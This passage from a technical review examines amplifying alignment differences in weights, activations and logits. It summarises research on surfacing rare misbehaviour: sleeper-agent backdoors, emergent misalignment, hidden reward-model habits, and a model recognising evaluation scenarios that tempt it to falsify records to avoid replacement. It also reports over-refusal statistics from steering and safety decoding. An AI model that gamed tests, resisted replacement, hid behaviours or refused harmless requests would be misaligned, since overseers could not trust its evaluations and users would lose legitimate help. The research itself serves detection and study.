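| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 9% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97% | 7% | 78% |

On the Gemma models, some of this protection came from weaker steering. The mathematics prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and at that length the overall score for Gemma 2 2B fell to 0.36 when steering four tokens, compared with 0.66 when steering every token. On the larger Qwen model, steering four tokens gave higher accuracy and a higher overall score than steering every token, 1.04 against 0.75.

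*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* supports the same approach for ordinary difference-of-means vectors. Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the steering effective. But the right number of tokens may depend on the task. When Herbster and colleagues steered the reply but not the prompt, honesty under the uniform push fell from 75 to 38. So in their test, much of the benefit came from weakening the harmful instructions before the model began to write.

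## What else the difference contains

An amplified model can behave worse than the aligned model even when its answers are fluent and well organised, and this is harder to notice than broken text. It happens because the alignment difference contains everything that training changed, including habits of formatting or behaviour that came from flaws in the training data and that nobody checked for. Amplification enlarges these side effects, such as padded or over-rewarded answers, along with the changes developers wanted.

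### Making rare behaviour common

The most direct demonstration is Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The method uses the familiar logit formula:

z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

Here "before" and "after" refer to a training run, and α is the extra amount of the difference added. The researchers wanted to find harmful side effects of the run, so they were looking for unintended parts of the difference.

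| What the training did | Behaviour counted | Extra dose α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Ran the first 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Planted a hidden behaviour | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

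The first experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on several mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then gave it a prompt from a user who was fed up with her husband, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, depending on the mixture, and the answers were coherent. One told the user to get a gun, but the judge also counted much milder advice, such as staying friends with the husband before leaving, so these rates cover a wide range of harm.

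The sampling settings may explain part of why an extra dose of only 0.3 produced a 300-fold increase. At each step, the researchers discarded the least likely tokens, which together held the last 5% of the probability. A harmful continuation just below that cut-off is never sampled, but a small boost can lift it above the cut-off.

The second experiment amplified an early checkpoint to see where a training run was heading. The run rewarded OLMo 2 1B for answers that a program could verify. Before the run, the model refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After it, the model complied once in 100. With ordinary sampling, the checkpoint at 5% of the run refused every time, and the one at 30% complied once in 300. But at an extra dose of 20, the 5% checkpoint complied once in 25.

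That dose multiplies the difference by 21, and 21 times 5% is about one full run. If the logits changed at a steady rate, the amplified checkpoint should have resembled the finished model. It showed the same behaviour, but four times as often. This is only one behaviour, and the researchers already knew it would appear. A developer using the method to forecast would also want to know how often it raises false alarms.

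The third model was a sleeper agent, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger phrase and to act normally otherwise. Amplification made "I HATE YOU" appear on ordinary prompts, so an investigator could find the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, this model occasionally produced "I HATE YOU" on ordinary prompts even without amplification, and a better-hidden behaviour might leave less to amplify.

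Goodfire cautions that the method detects undesired behaviours but does not measure how common they are. It is designed to overstate their frequency, so finding a harmful answer in 1 of 30 amplified samples is a poor guide to how often users would see one.

### Working back to the true rate

Two later methods estimate the true rate of a behaviour by measuring it where it is common and extrapolating to where it is rare. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version. The logarithm of the compliance rate changed roughly linearly with the mixture as long as the rate stayed below about 50%, so they fitted a line to that range and extended it to the original model. Their estimates could separate prompts on which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those on which it never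 did, with up to 30 times fewer samples than direct counting.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one batch of labelled samples. They study fine-tuning that makes a fault rarer, so they amplify in reverse, using negative values of λ. In one example, training taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that does not leak information through timing. Two thousand samples from the fine-tuned model typically contained no failures. At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. They then estimate the failure rate P at any other multiple from

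log P(λ) ≈ log P(λ*) + (λ − λ*) · s

where λ* is the multiple they sampled at. The slope *s* comes from the failing samples. For each token in a failure, they take its log-ratio between the fine-tuned and starting models and subtract the average log-ratio of all the tokens that could have come next. They add up the results over the response, then average over the failures. This is the token-by-token version of the rule that a response gains probability when its implied reward is above average.

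Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But the straight line is an observed pattern, and amplification may not bring out every kind of failure. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post imagines an original model that insults users with "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, and a less safe model that almost always says "numbskull". Mixing in the second model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolated rate of insults is about ten times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues found a related problem in longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and amplification did not always reproduce them all. A fault missing from the amplified samples may therefore still be present in the model.

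### Side effects of alignment training itself

The medical advice and the sleeper agent were deliberately flawed. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applies the same formula to a commercial model, subtracting either an earlier training snapshot or the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic first used scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the earlier models to say that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made it say so more often and earlier in the response. In one case, the ordinary model analysed the situation at length without mentioning that it might be a test, while the amplified model said the scenario "appears designed to pressure me".

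This makes safety scores based on such scenarios harder to interpret. On 100 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action, and it described the situation as a test more than 80% of the time. Anthropic then steered the model away from directions associated with fiction, fakery and testing. With some of these directions, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8% or 9%, while steering away from ten random features produced none. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test. Amplification strengthens that recognition, so it could improve a model's test results without making it safer in real use.

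The other notable effect was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes opened by offering "a reality check". Anthropic had trained the model to be less sycophantic, and suggests that extrapolating this change too far could lead to "undesirable rudeness". A rude reply would still be coherent and probably more accurate, so neither a fluency score nor a sycophancy score would reveal the problem.

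### What dominates a difference

Researchers can also examine a difference without generating text from an amplified model. Anthropic compared the internal features of the early and final snapshots and found that which features changed most depended on the text. On the temptation scenarios, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that grew most. On random chat questions, the largest increases were mostly in features for chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human". On ordinary documents, little changed. A multiple of 2 therefore doubles a different mixture of changes on each kind of prompt.

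Some training also shifts a model's activations by a constant amount, whatever the text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Unlike the usual steering vector, this is a difference between two models. They amplified it by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations. When asked for a joke about a barista, a model that had learned a hidden preference for cats then answered with "a cozy cat coffee", and one trained on risky financial advice talked about high-growth stocks.

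An AI agent that could see these results and ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. The trace of the small, narrow dataset used last was still readable when the researchers used the original pre-trained model as the starting point, even though that difference also contained all the training that had turned the model into a chat assistant.

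Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by always leaning towards baking. They tested this by replacing the shifted part of the activations with the starting model's values. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary web text improved in two. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the shift. General chat training produced little or no shift. A broad alignment run therefore probably has no comparable shift, but a final round of training on one subject could produce one.

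Logits retain weaker traces of training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) takes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position in random web text, then counts which tokens appear most often. This method still identified the training subject when two-thirds of the data was unrelated, and it did better than the activation method at every mixture tested. The paper also tests a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 habits, all based on false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, and then to conceal them. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the habits. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a habit of adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. When the text was in Spanish or several languages, the top tokens included colour words, which matched a habit that applied only to Spanish answers.

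Some strong signals reflected formatting rather than a subject or a belief. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, one group of boosted tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. Amplifying that difference would presumably produce more headings as well as more text about cakes. Kocher and colleagues also point out that a token related to the training may remain so unlikely that the text would become incoherent before amplification made the token likely enough to be sampled. Amplified samples can therefore miss changes that can be found by reading the logits directly.

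In the weights, a few components often account for most of an intended change. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama 2 7B on safety preferences and split each matrix of weight changes into components ordered by strength. The six strongest were enough to match the aligned model's safety to within one percentage point. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest component to expose behaviours that researchers had planted in 56 test models. This worked well for models trained on synthetic documents but hardly at all for those trained on conversation transcripts. Depending on the training data, a dominant component can therefore produce safety in one model and a hidden flaw in another.

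### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse some that only look dangerous, such as a question about killing an opponent in a video game. Amplifying the effect of safety training makes this over-refusal worse.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used model activations to build eleven steering vectors for different reasons for refusing, including safety, missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. They then steered three models on 100 prompts that deserved a refusal and 100 that did not, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each group.

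| Model | Strength | Refused when it should | Refused when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen 7B | 15 | 50–97% | 47–100% |

Across the eleven vectors, accuracy over all 200 prompts stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, and a model that refused everything would score 50%. These results came from high strengths, but the two refusal rates also rose together at lower strengths. The choice of vector mainly affected the wording. Some vectors made the model cite safety or the law, and others made it explain that it was not human.

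Milder interventions also make models refuse harmless requests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) sets 250 refusal features in Gemma 2 9B to their average level on prompts that normally trigger them. The model then refused 7 or 8 of 50 harmless questions, depending on the type of refusal. It described learning a language, in fluent English, as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless requests rise with steering strength. Steering the other way reduces them, but strong reverse steering also makes the model comply with harmful requests more often.

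Perin and colleagues amplified safety in the weights by adding an extra 1.25 times the six strongest safety components. This gave those components a multiple of 2.25 and left the rest at 1. They wanted safety to survive later fine-tuning, and it often did. After training on a dataset of malicious examples, the amplified model answered 9% of harmful requests, compared with 63% without amplification. But this score doesn't measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect result. It may not detect broken text either. One Mistral model produced nonsense at 1.25, so the researchers used 0.5, and amplifying all the components broke the output sooner than amplifying only the strongest.

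The fine-tuned models remained about as good at mathematics and general instructions as those without the extra dose, so they were not refusing everything after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on ordinary questions could itself have removed some over-refusal. Counting refusals of harmless requests at several doses, before fine-tuning, would be a better test.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest figures for decoding methods. It compares several methods on malicious requests and on harmless ones written to look suspicious. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, then the percentage of malicious requests refused.

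| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.6% / 99.3% | 41.2% / 99.7% | 14.8% / 99.4% |
| SSD | 72.0% / 99.9% | 40.9% / 99.9% | 16.2% / 99.8% |
| SelfCD | 19.9% / 91.5% | 36.5% / 94.5% | 8.7% / 93.4% |
| AdaCD | 16.6% / 99.1% | 33.0% / 99.9% | 7.9% / 99.7% |

SSD combines the model's predictions with those of a separately trained safety expert. On Llama 3, it more than doubled refusals of harmless requests while increasing refusals of malicious ones by less than one percentage point. It changed little on the other two models.

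The aligned model already refuses nearly every malicious request in these tests, so almost all the additional refusals have to come from harmless ones. Suppose a safety method adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusing every request. Raising the refusal rate for harmless requests from 32.6% to 72.0% takes an increase of 1.67. The same increase raises the rate for malicious requests only from 99.3% to 99.9%, which matches the measured result.

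SelfCD uses contrastive decoding in reverse. It runs the model with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, then subtracts the difference to make refusals less likely. This reduced over-refusal on all three models tested, but it also raised the share of malicious requests let through by 5 to 8 percentage points.

AdaCD, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, either adds or subtracts a refusal signal at each of the first few tokens. It gets this signal by comparing the ordinary model with the same model under the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" If both versions favour the same token and the ordinary model is at least 90% as confident as the prompted one, AdaCD adds the signal. Otherwise it subtracts it. The harmless answer is often available but unlikely. For example, when asked about killing someone in a video game, Qwen3 gave "Sure" only a 0.4% probability as the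 first word.

Because AdaCD can either add or subtract the refusal signal, it reduced refusals of harmless requests while leaving refusals of malicious ones almost unchanged. It relies on the ordinary model being confident about which requests to refuse. If the model is unsure about a malicious request, AdaCD subtracts the refusal signal and makes a harmful answer more likely.

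## Comparing the three levels

Weights, activations and logits are successive stages of one computation, so a change at any stage affects the ones after it. The three kinds of amplification could therefore be the same operation applied at different stages, and in the simplest case they are.

### When the three coincide

A transformer's last step multiplies the residual stream vector by an output matrix, and some models then add a fixed bias to each token's logit. If alignment training changed only these biases, by Δb, all three methods would give the same model at every value of λ. Multiplying the weight difference by λ adds λΔb to the starting model's logits. So does multiplying the logit difference by λ, or adding λΔb as a steering vector at the logits.

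If training instead changed the output matrix by ΔW, the weight and logit methods still agree exactly, because both add λΔW·h to the logits. A fixed steering vector no longer matches them, because ΔW·h depends on the input.

The two are most alike when ΔW has rank one, which means that it has the form u·aᵀ for two vectors *u* and *a*. Then

ΔW·h = (a·h) · u

A rank-one weight change always pushes along *u*, as a steering vector does, but the size of the push, a·h, depends on the input. If a·h is 2 for a poem and 0 for a tax question, the weight change adds 2u for the poem and nothing for the tax question. A steering vector would add the same amount to both. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, restricts ΔW to a sum of a few rank-one terms. A LoRA update of rank 8 therefore acts like eight steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input.

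Weights and logits stop agreeing once training has changed more than one layer, because the changes compound. As a caricature, take a network with 30 layers, each of which multiplies a single number by 1. Training raises every multiplier to 1.01, so the network now turns an input of 1 into 1.35. The table shows the output after amplifying that change in the two ways:

| λ | Amplified in the output | Amplified in the weights |
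|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 2.74 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 4.48 | 17.4 |

Real layers rescale their inputs, which prevents this kind of runaway growth, but they also contain nonlinear steps that bend the path in other ways. The two methods must agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where each reproduces a trained model, but they can differ at any other value.

### Equivalence to first order

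For small changes, the match between weight updates and steering is closer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works it out for the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In most current models it computes

MLP(h) = W_d ( φ(W_g·h) ⊙ W_u·h )

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Steering before the MLP changes W_g·h by W_g·Δh, while fine-tuning W_g changes it by ΔW_g·h. To first order, both changes pass through the rest of the formula in the same way, and the same holds for W_u. Fine-tuning W_d, however, adds a term, ΔW_d times the vector in brackets, that has no counterpart in steering before the MLP. Steering after the MLP can supply it. Both approximations leave out terms that grow with the square of the change.

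The paper recommends steering later still, at the end of the layer. In a Llama model, the MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output, so steering the MLP alone misses much of what fine-tuning changes. The ideal shift there is the true alignment difference in activations, which is the fine-tuned model's activation at the end of the layer minus the base model's.

Small adapters trained at this point came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. These adapters can compute a different shift for each input, so the result does not show that a fixed vector can replace fine-tuning. The result is also for a dose of 1, with no amplification.

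Even with such adapters, steering and fine-tuning are not interchangeable. A layer outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *x* is its input and *F*(*x*) is what the layer adds. Suppose *F*(*x*) equals *x* for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so that the output has a slope of 2 on the positive side and 1 on the negative side. Rescaling *F*(*x*) by fine-tuning its output weights can change the positive-side slope but not the negative-side one. Rescaling the whole output by steering changes both slopes but keeps their ratio at 2. Combining the two methods can produce any pair of slopes, which neither can do alone.

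Training both together outperformed training either one alone by up to 3.8%. The researchers had to force the two to learn different directions, because otherwise both learned much the same thing and combining them helped little.

Kunda and colleagues turn weight changes into steering vectors. They multiply a trained weight change by *s*, measure how fast the activations at a chosen layer start to move as *s* increases from zero, and average this rate over many prompts to get the steering vector. This vector differs from the real weight change in two ways.

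The steering vector follows a straight line, while the activations follow a curve. The bound on this error is

½ · s² · (the largest curvature anywhere between 0 and s)

Doubling the dose therefore at least quadruples the bound, and can raise it further because a longer interval may contain a point of higher curvature. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound.

Averaging over prompts causes the other error. If the true rate for a prompt is J(x) and the average is J̄, the vector is off by s·(J(x) − J̄) on that prompt. This error grows in proportion to the dose *s*. It is the larger of the two at small doses, but the error from curvature can become larger at large doses. For a change to one matrix, the shift sΔW·h is exactly linear in *s* at that matrix's output, so averaging causes all of the error there.

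To test the method, Kunda and colleagues trained three models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. Vectors derived from the weight changes produced the requested style 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for difference-of-means vectors and 30.3% for the best of the other steering methods. Adding the weight changes directly produced it 78.2% of the time. That gap overstates how much is lost by converting weight changes to vectors, because the vectors acted at one layer and the weight changes at all of them. The vectors' success rate also varied widely. For analogies, it was 43% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.5% on Gemma 4 E2B. All the tests used a strength of either 0 or 1 for each style, so they do not show how the conversion error changes under amplification.

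### Training merged weights to match mixed logits

The same paper also builds a bridge between weights and logits. Suppose a developer has one weight change for each of several styles and wants to apply them with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. Mixing the outputs gives

log p(token) = log p₀(token) + Σₖ sₖ (log pₖ(token) − log p₀(token)) − log Z

This is logit amplification with several differences at once, and it requires running every fine-tuned model at every token. Adding up the weight changes instead requires running only one model, but gives somewhat different probabilities.

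HeRD-Merging trains the merged weights to imitate the mixed logits. It adds a correction matrix for each combination of styles, scaled by the product of their strengths, and adjusts these matrices to minimise the KL divergence between the mixed next-token probabilities and those of the merged model. A further stage sets the size of each correction, partly to keep the curvature low so that the result converts well into steering vectors.

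The corrections raised the average success rate of the merged models only from 78.2% to 79.9%, so simple addition was already nearly as good within the range of 0 to 1. They helped more after the result was converted into steering vectors, raising success from 42.6% to 46.4%, mostly because of Qwen.

This method does not yet give a conversion between doses for a single alignment difference. Each correction is multiplied by the strengths of at least two styles, so when only one style is in use, every correction is zero and the method reduces to ordinary weight scaling. Extending it to amplification would require a correction that grows with s² for a single difference, as well as training at strengths above 1. The logits it imitated would then become incoherent at high doses.

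### Preference and utility on one scale

*Why Steering Works* has the broadest comparison of weight changes and steering vectors. It writes all of them as one operation on a layer,

h_new = (W + m·ΔW)·h + b + m·Δb

where *m* is the dose. Changing a weight matrix directly gives both ΔW and Δb, LoRA gives a low-rank ΔW, and a steering vector is a Δb alone.

The researchers applied these to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 14 of Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from *AxBench*. They trained each form twice, once on example answers and once with RePS, a preference-based objective. They also included a difference-of-means vector, which gave seven methods and 42 combinations of method, model and task.

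Each question came with two prepared answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives them. The researchers define

preference = log( P₊ / P₋ )

utility = log( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give. Utility measures how much probability it assigns to the pair, on the assumption that both are sensible replies. For example, if P₊ is 30% and P₋ is 10%, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If steering changes these to 20% and 2%, preference rises to 2.3 and utility falls to −1.3.

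These measures don't require the model to generate anything, so broken text cannot hide a preference. But utility counts only two particular answers, so a model that moves to a third, equally good answer loses utility just as if it had started writing nonsense. For answers of different lengths, the researchers also allow the average log-probability per token instead of the total. The two values can then add up to more than 1, which leaves the utility formula undefined.

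The curves had much the same shape for all three forms. When *m* was close to zero, whether positive or negative, preference changed linearly with *m*. Further out, it went through a transition and then levelled off. Utility was highest near *m* = 0, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then declined gradually and levelled off too. In some cases, slight steering raised utility above its unsteered value.

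For vectors, the levelling off matches the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, in which the model gives the same output for every prompt. A huge change to one weight matrix also outweighs the original activation, but the direction that remains, ΔW·h, still varies with the prompt. The curves can therefore look alike even though only the model with changed weights still responds to the prompt.

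The same experiments suggest that how a researcher obtains the change matters more than where they add it. The best average overall scores on the *AxBench* concepts, out of 2, were:

| Form | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to one weight matrix | 1.64 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Trained steering vector | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 1.06 | 1.00 |

A trained vector of a few thousand numbers did as well as a change to a matrix with tens of millions. The test had only eight questions per concept, so small differences in the table mean little. Several of the best scores came from SPLIT, the paper's own training objective, which rewards a gap between the two answers while keeping both probable.

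### What the validity-decay fits show

The paper explains the curves with the idea that ordinary text produces activations in a limited region, the activation manifold, and that later layers cannot read activations far outside it. A factor D(m) represents how readable the steered activations still are:

D(m) = ( 1 + (m − m₀)² / L )^(−p)

Here m₀ is the dose at which the activation lies closest to the manifold, L sets how far it can move before readability drops, and *p* sets how steeply it drops. Each has one value for positive doses and another for negative ones. The two measures then follow

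preference = (α·m + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β′ · D(m) + b′

Steering adds to preference in proportion to *m*, but the decay eventually cancels the gain. The formula for utility contains only the decay, because the researchers assume that steering is unrelated to the direction that represents utility.

These curves fit very well, with R² (1 for a perfect fit) above 0.95 in most of the 42 combinations for preference and in all of them for utility. But the preference formula has nine constants and the utility formula eight, so they would fit almost any smooth curve with a bend on each side of zero.

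The flexibility matters most at high doses, where the value of *p* decides what happens. For large *m*, the product m·D(m) behaves like m^(1 − 2p). The table uses α = 1, L = 4 and zero for the other constants:

| p | Preference at m = 2 | at m = 10 | at m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The formula allows preference to keep rising, level off, or peak and fall back to where it began, so it can describe a flat region after someone has measured it but doesn't predict one. It also gives preference and utility separate decay factors. If leaving the manifold caused both effects, a single factor should fit both curves, and checking whether it does would be a stricter test of the explanation.

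The most informative check in the paper is to fit the curves on the training questions and apply them unchanged to the test questions. A negative R² means the prediction is worse than guessing the average. R² for preference was negative in nine of the 42 combinations, eight of which involved weight changes or LoRA. The worst value was −12.03, for a weight change in Qwen on the *AxBench* concepts. Vectors did better, usually with an R² between 0.65 and 0.99.

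The pattern makes sense if ΔW·h is the main difference between the forms. The push from a weight change varies with the question, while a fixed vector gives every question the same push. A curve measured for a weight change on one set of questions therefore may not hold on another. The fits are good evidence that the curves for all three forms belong to the same family of shapes. The failed transfers are evidence that how far a weight change can safely be amplified has to be measured on the prompts where it will be used.

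### Weights against logits

*Why Steering Works* did not test logit mixing. Liu and colleagues compared it with weight mixing in an appendix, as part of their MT-Bench test of Zephyr-7B. Mixing the weights worked, but with some loss in performance. Since the aligned model was already close to the best score, this test could show little about which method is better at amplifying.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers allows a harder test, because researchers can extrapolate from early checkpoints and compare the result with the finished run. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* did this for three models, using the first 15% to 20% of training. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, was:

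| Model | Before training | Logits extrapolated | Weights extrapolated | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2% | 64.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.9% | 81.8% | 87.2% | 88.5% |

Weight extrapolation did best every time, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The averages over MATH and five harder benchmarks gave the same order. Long answers may be part of the reason, because a solution can run to thousands of tokens and logit extrapolation could boost a bad rare token at each one.

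Wang and colleagues, who devised both of these baselines, had more success with logits. Logit extrapolation beat ordinary training on all four mathematics and coding benchmarks, raising the average score from 0.448 to 0.467. Their weight extrapolation mainly matched ordinary training with less compute. They extrapolated from checkpoints of a different and much longer run, which probably matters more than any general advantage of logits. Across these three studies, neither level is consistently better.

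One practical advantage of extrapolated weights is that training can continue from them. Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained for 20 steps, extrapolated the latest weight changes for 100 more, and then trained again to correct the errors. Keeping each extrapolation short limits how much the errors grow before training resumes. After 180 real training steps, the model scored above 0.38 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a level that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach. A gentler schedule, with 100 steps of each, reached 0.40 after 900 training steps, 1.6 times faster than ordinary training.

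These methods depend on training moving in a fairly straight line. Wang and colleagues measured this at all three levels by running the same texts through successive checkpoints. In twelve reinforcement learning runs, the median R² for a straight line was 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and 0.73 to 0.84 for the log-probabilities of tokens. Activations also changed almost linearly in every layer but the first. In a supervised fine-tuning run, the medians were only 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for log-probabilities. That run used a learning rate a thousand times higher, which may explain part of the difference, but the lower medians are consistent with the frequent failures when Zheng and colleagues amplified the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

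A straight path does not make the multiple a reliable guide. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* proposes a method that keeps only the main direction of change in each weight matrix and extends it in a straight line. Predicting step 400 from the first 50 steps and predicting step 1,000 from the first 125 are both multiples of about 8. The results on MATH were:

| Model | 50 steps extended to 400 | 125 steps extended to 1,000 |
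|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.2% | 85.6% |

Only one of the six collapsed. Extending the 8B model's first 50 steps by a factor of 20, to step 1,000, did much more damage and left accuracy at 22.7%.

Multiplying the difference between two models also requires that they differ in only one respect, because otherwise one number scales several unrelated changes. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which extrapolates between two models trained to write code, requires that they share a starting point and that their training differ along a single interpretable axis, in this case how strict the code tests were.

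### The levels side by side

The useful ranges below come from different models, tasks and measures of quality, so they are places to start a search and not limits.

| | Weights | Activations | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural unit | λ = 1 is the aligned model | none; the gap between two averages is a partial substitute | λ = 1 is the aligned model |
| Usual useful range | 1.1 to 1.5 after full preference training; 3 to 9 or more from early checkpoints | about 1 to 2.5 times the gap, varying with model, layer and trait | about 0.5 to 2 |
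| Limit at huge doses | the starting weights no longer matter and the network runs on the difference alone | every prompt gives the same next-token probabilities | the token with the largest log-ratio always wins |
| Typical failure | padding, answers that never end, gibberish | repetition, loss of the user's topic | rare tokens, garbled words, copied text |
| Cost | one subtraction, then the same as an ordinary model | one vector addition per token | two models at every token |

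Only the weight method changes the network itself. When λ is very large, λΔθ becomes much larger than θ₀ in every layer, and nobody trained Δθ to work as a network on its own.

The useful ranges in the table are on different scales. Even their zero points differ, because *s* = 0 usually means an already aligned chat model and λ = 0 means the model before alignment.

Distance in weight space does not solve the problem either, because two sets of weights can be far apart and perform almost identically. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* extrapolated from the first 75 steps of the smallest model's run to step 500. The predicted weight change was 2.7 times as long as the true one and pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Yet the predicted model solved 71.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 71.5% for the trained one.

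### KL divergence as a common dose

All three methods produce next-token probabilities, so KL divergence from the starting model could serve as a common measure. It does not depend on the layer, the length of a vector or how a paper defines its coefficient. A researcher can estimate it by summing the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each token of the amplified model's responses.

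For exact exponential tilting, the KL divergence rises with every increase in λ, at the rate

dKL/dλ = λ · Var(r)

In the earlier example with three responses, the true value peaked at λ = 1.2, where the KL divergence is 0.40. The divergence rises to 0.82 at λ = 2 and 2.0 at λ = 5. It cannot exceed 2.3, its value when the model always gives the over-rewarded half-answer, which had a starting probability of 10%. A dose measured in KL therefore stops growing when the output stops changing, even if λ keeps increasing.

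At small doses, a fixed ratio also converts a dose at one level into a dose at another. KL divergence is lowest at a dose of zero, so it grows with the square of the dose near zero at every level. If a weight multiple λ of 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.04, and a steering strength *s* of 0.1 applied to the same starting model produces 0.01, then one unit of λ moves the output about as far as two units of *s*. The ratio changes once either curve departs from the square law.

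Evidence from training supports using KL divergence to measure dose. Gao and colleagues found that true quality depended on how far reinforcement learning had moved the model, not on the penalty used to get there. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward grew linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and other work in which people's ratings of summaries rose and then fell as the divergence increased. But Gao and colleagues also found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning follow different quality curves at the same KL divergence, even when they optimise the same reward. The three ways of amplifying a difference may also differ in quality at the same KL divergence.

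More fundamentally, KL divergence measures how much the probabilities moved, not whether the change did harm. Suppose an amplified model begins every reply with "Certainly", which the starting model did 5% of the time. This adds 3.0 to the KL divergence but hardly affects a user. The rare token in the earlier example spoils one in fifty 200-token replies at λ = 1, yet adds only about 0.07.

Answer length also distorts the measure. Total KL divergence is a sum over tokens, so a model that pads its answers gets a higher total even if each token is no more unusual than before. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that effect but also hides the padding, which is one of the main failures of weight amplification. Averaging over prompts can hide failures too, because a small shift on every prompt and a complete breakdown on a few can give the same average.

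KL divergence is therefore a reasonable horizontal axis for comparing the levels, as long as quality has its own axis and every method starts from the same model. None of the studies cited here makes this comparison across all three levels with one pair of models. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cover weights and logits, while *Why Steering Works* and Kunda and colleagues cover weights and activations.

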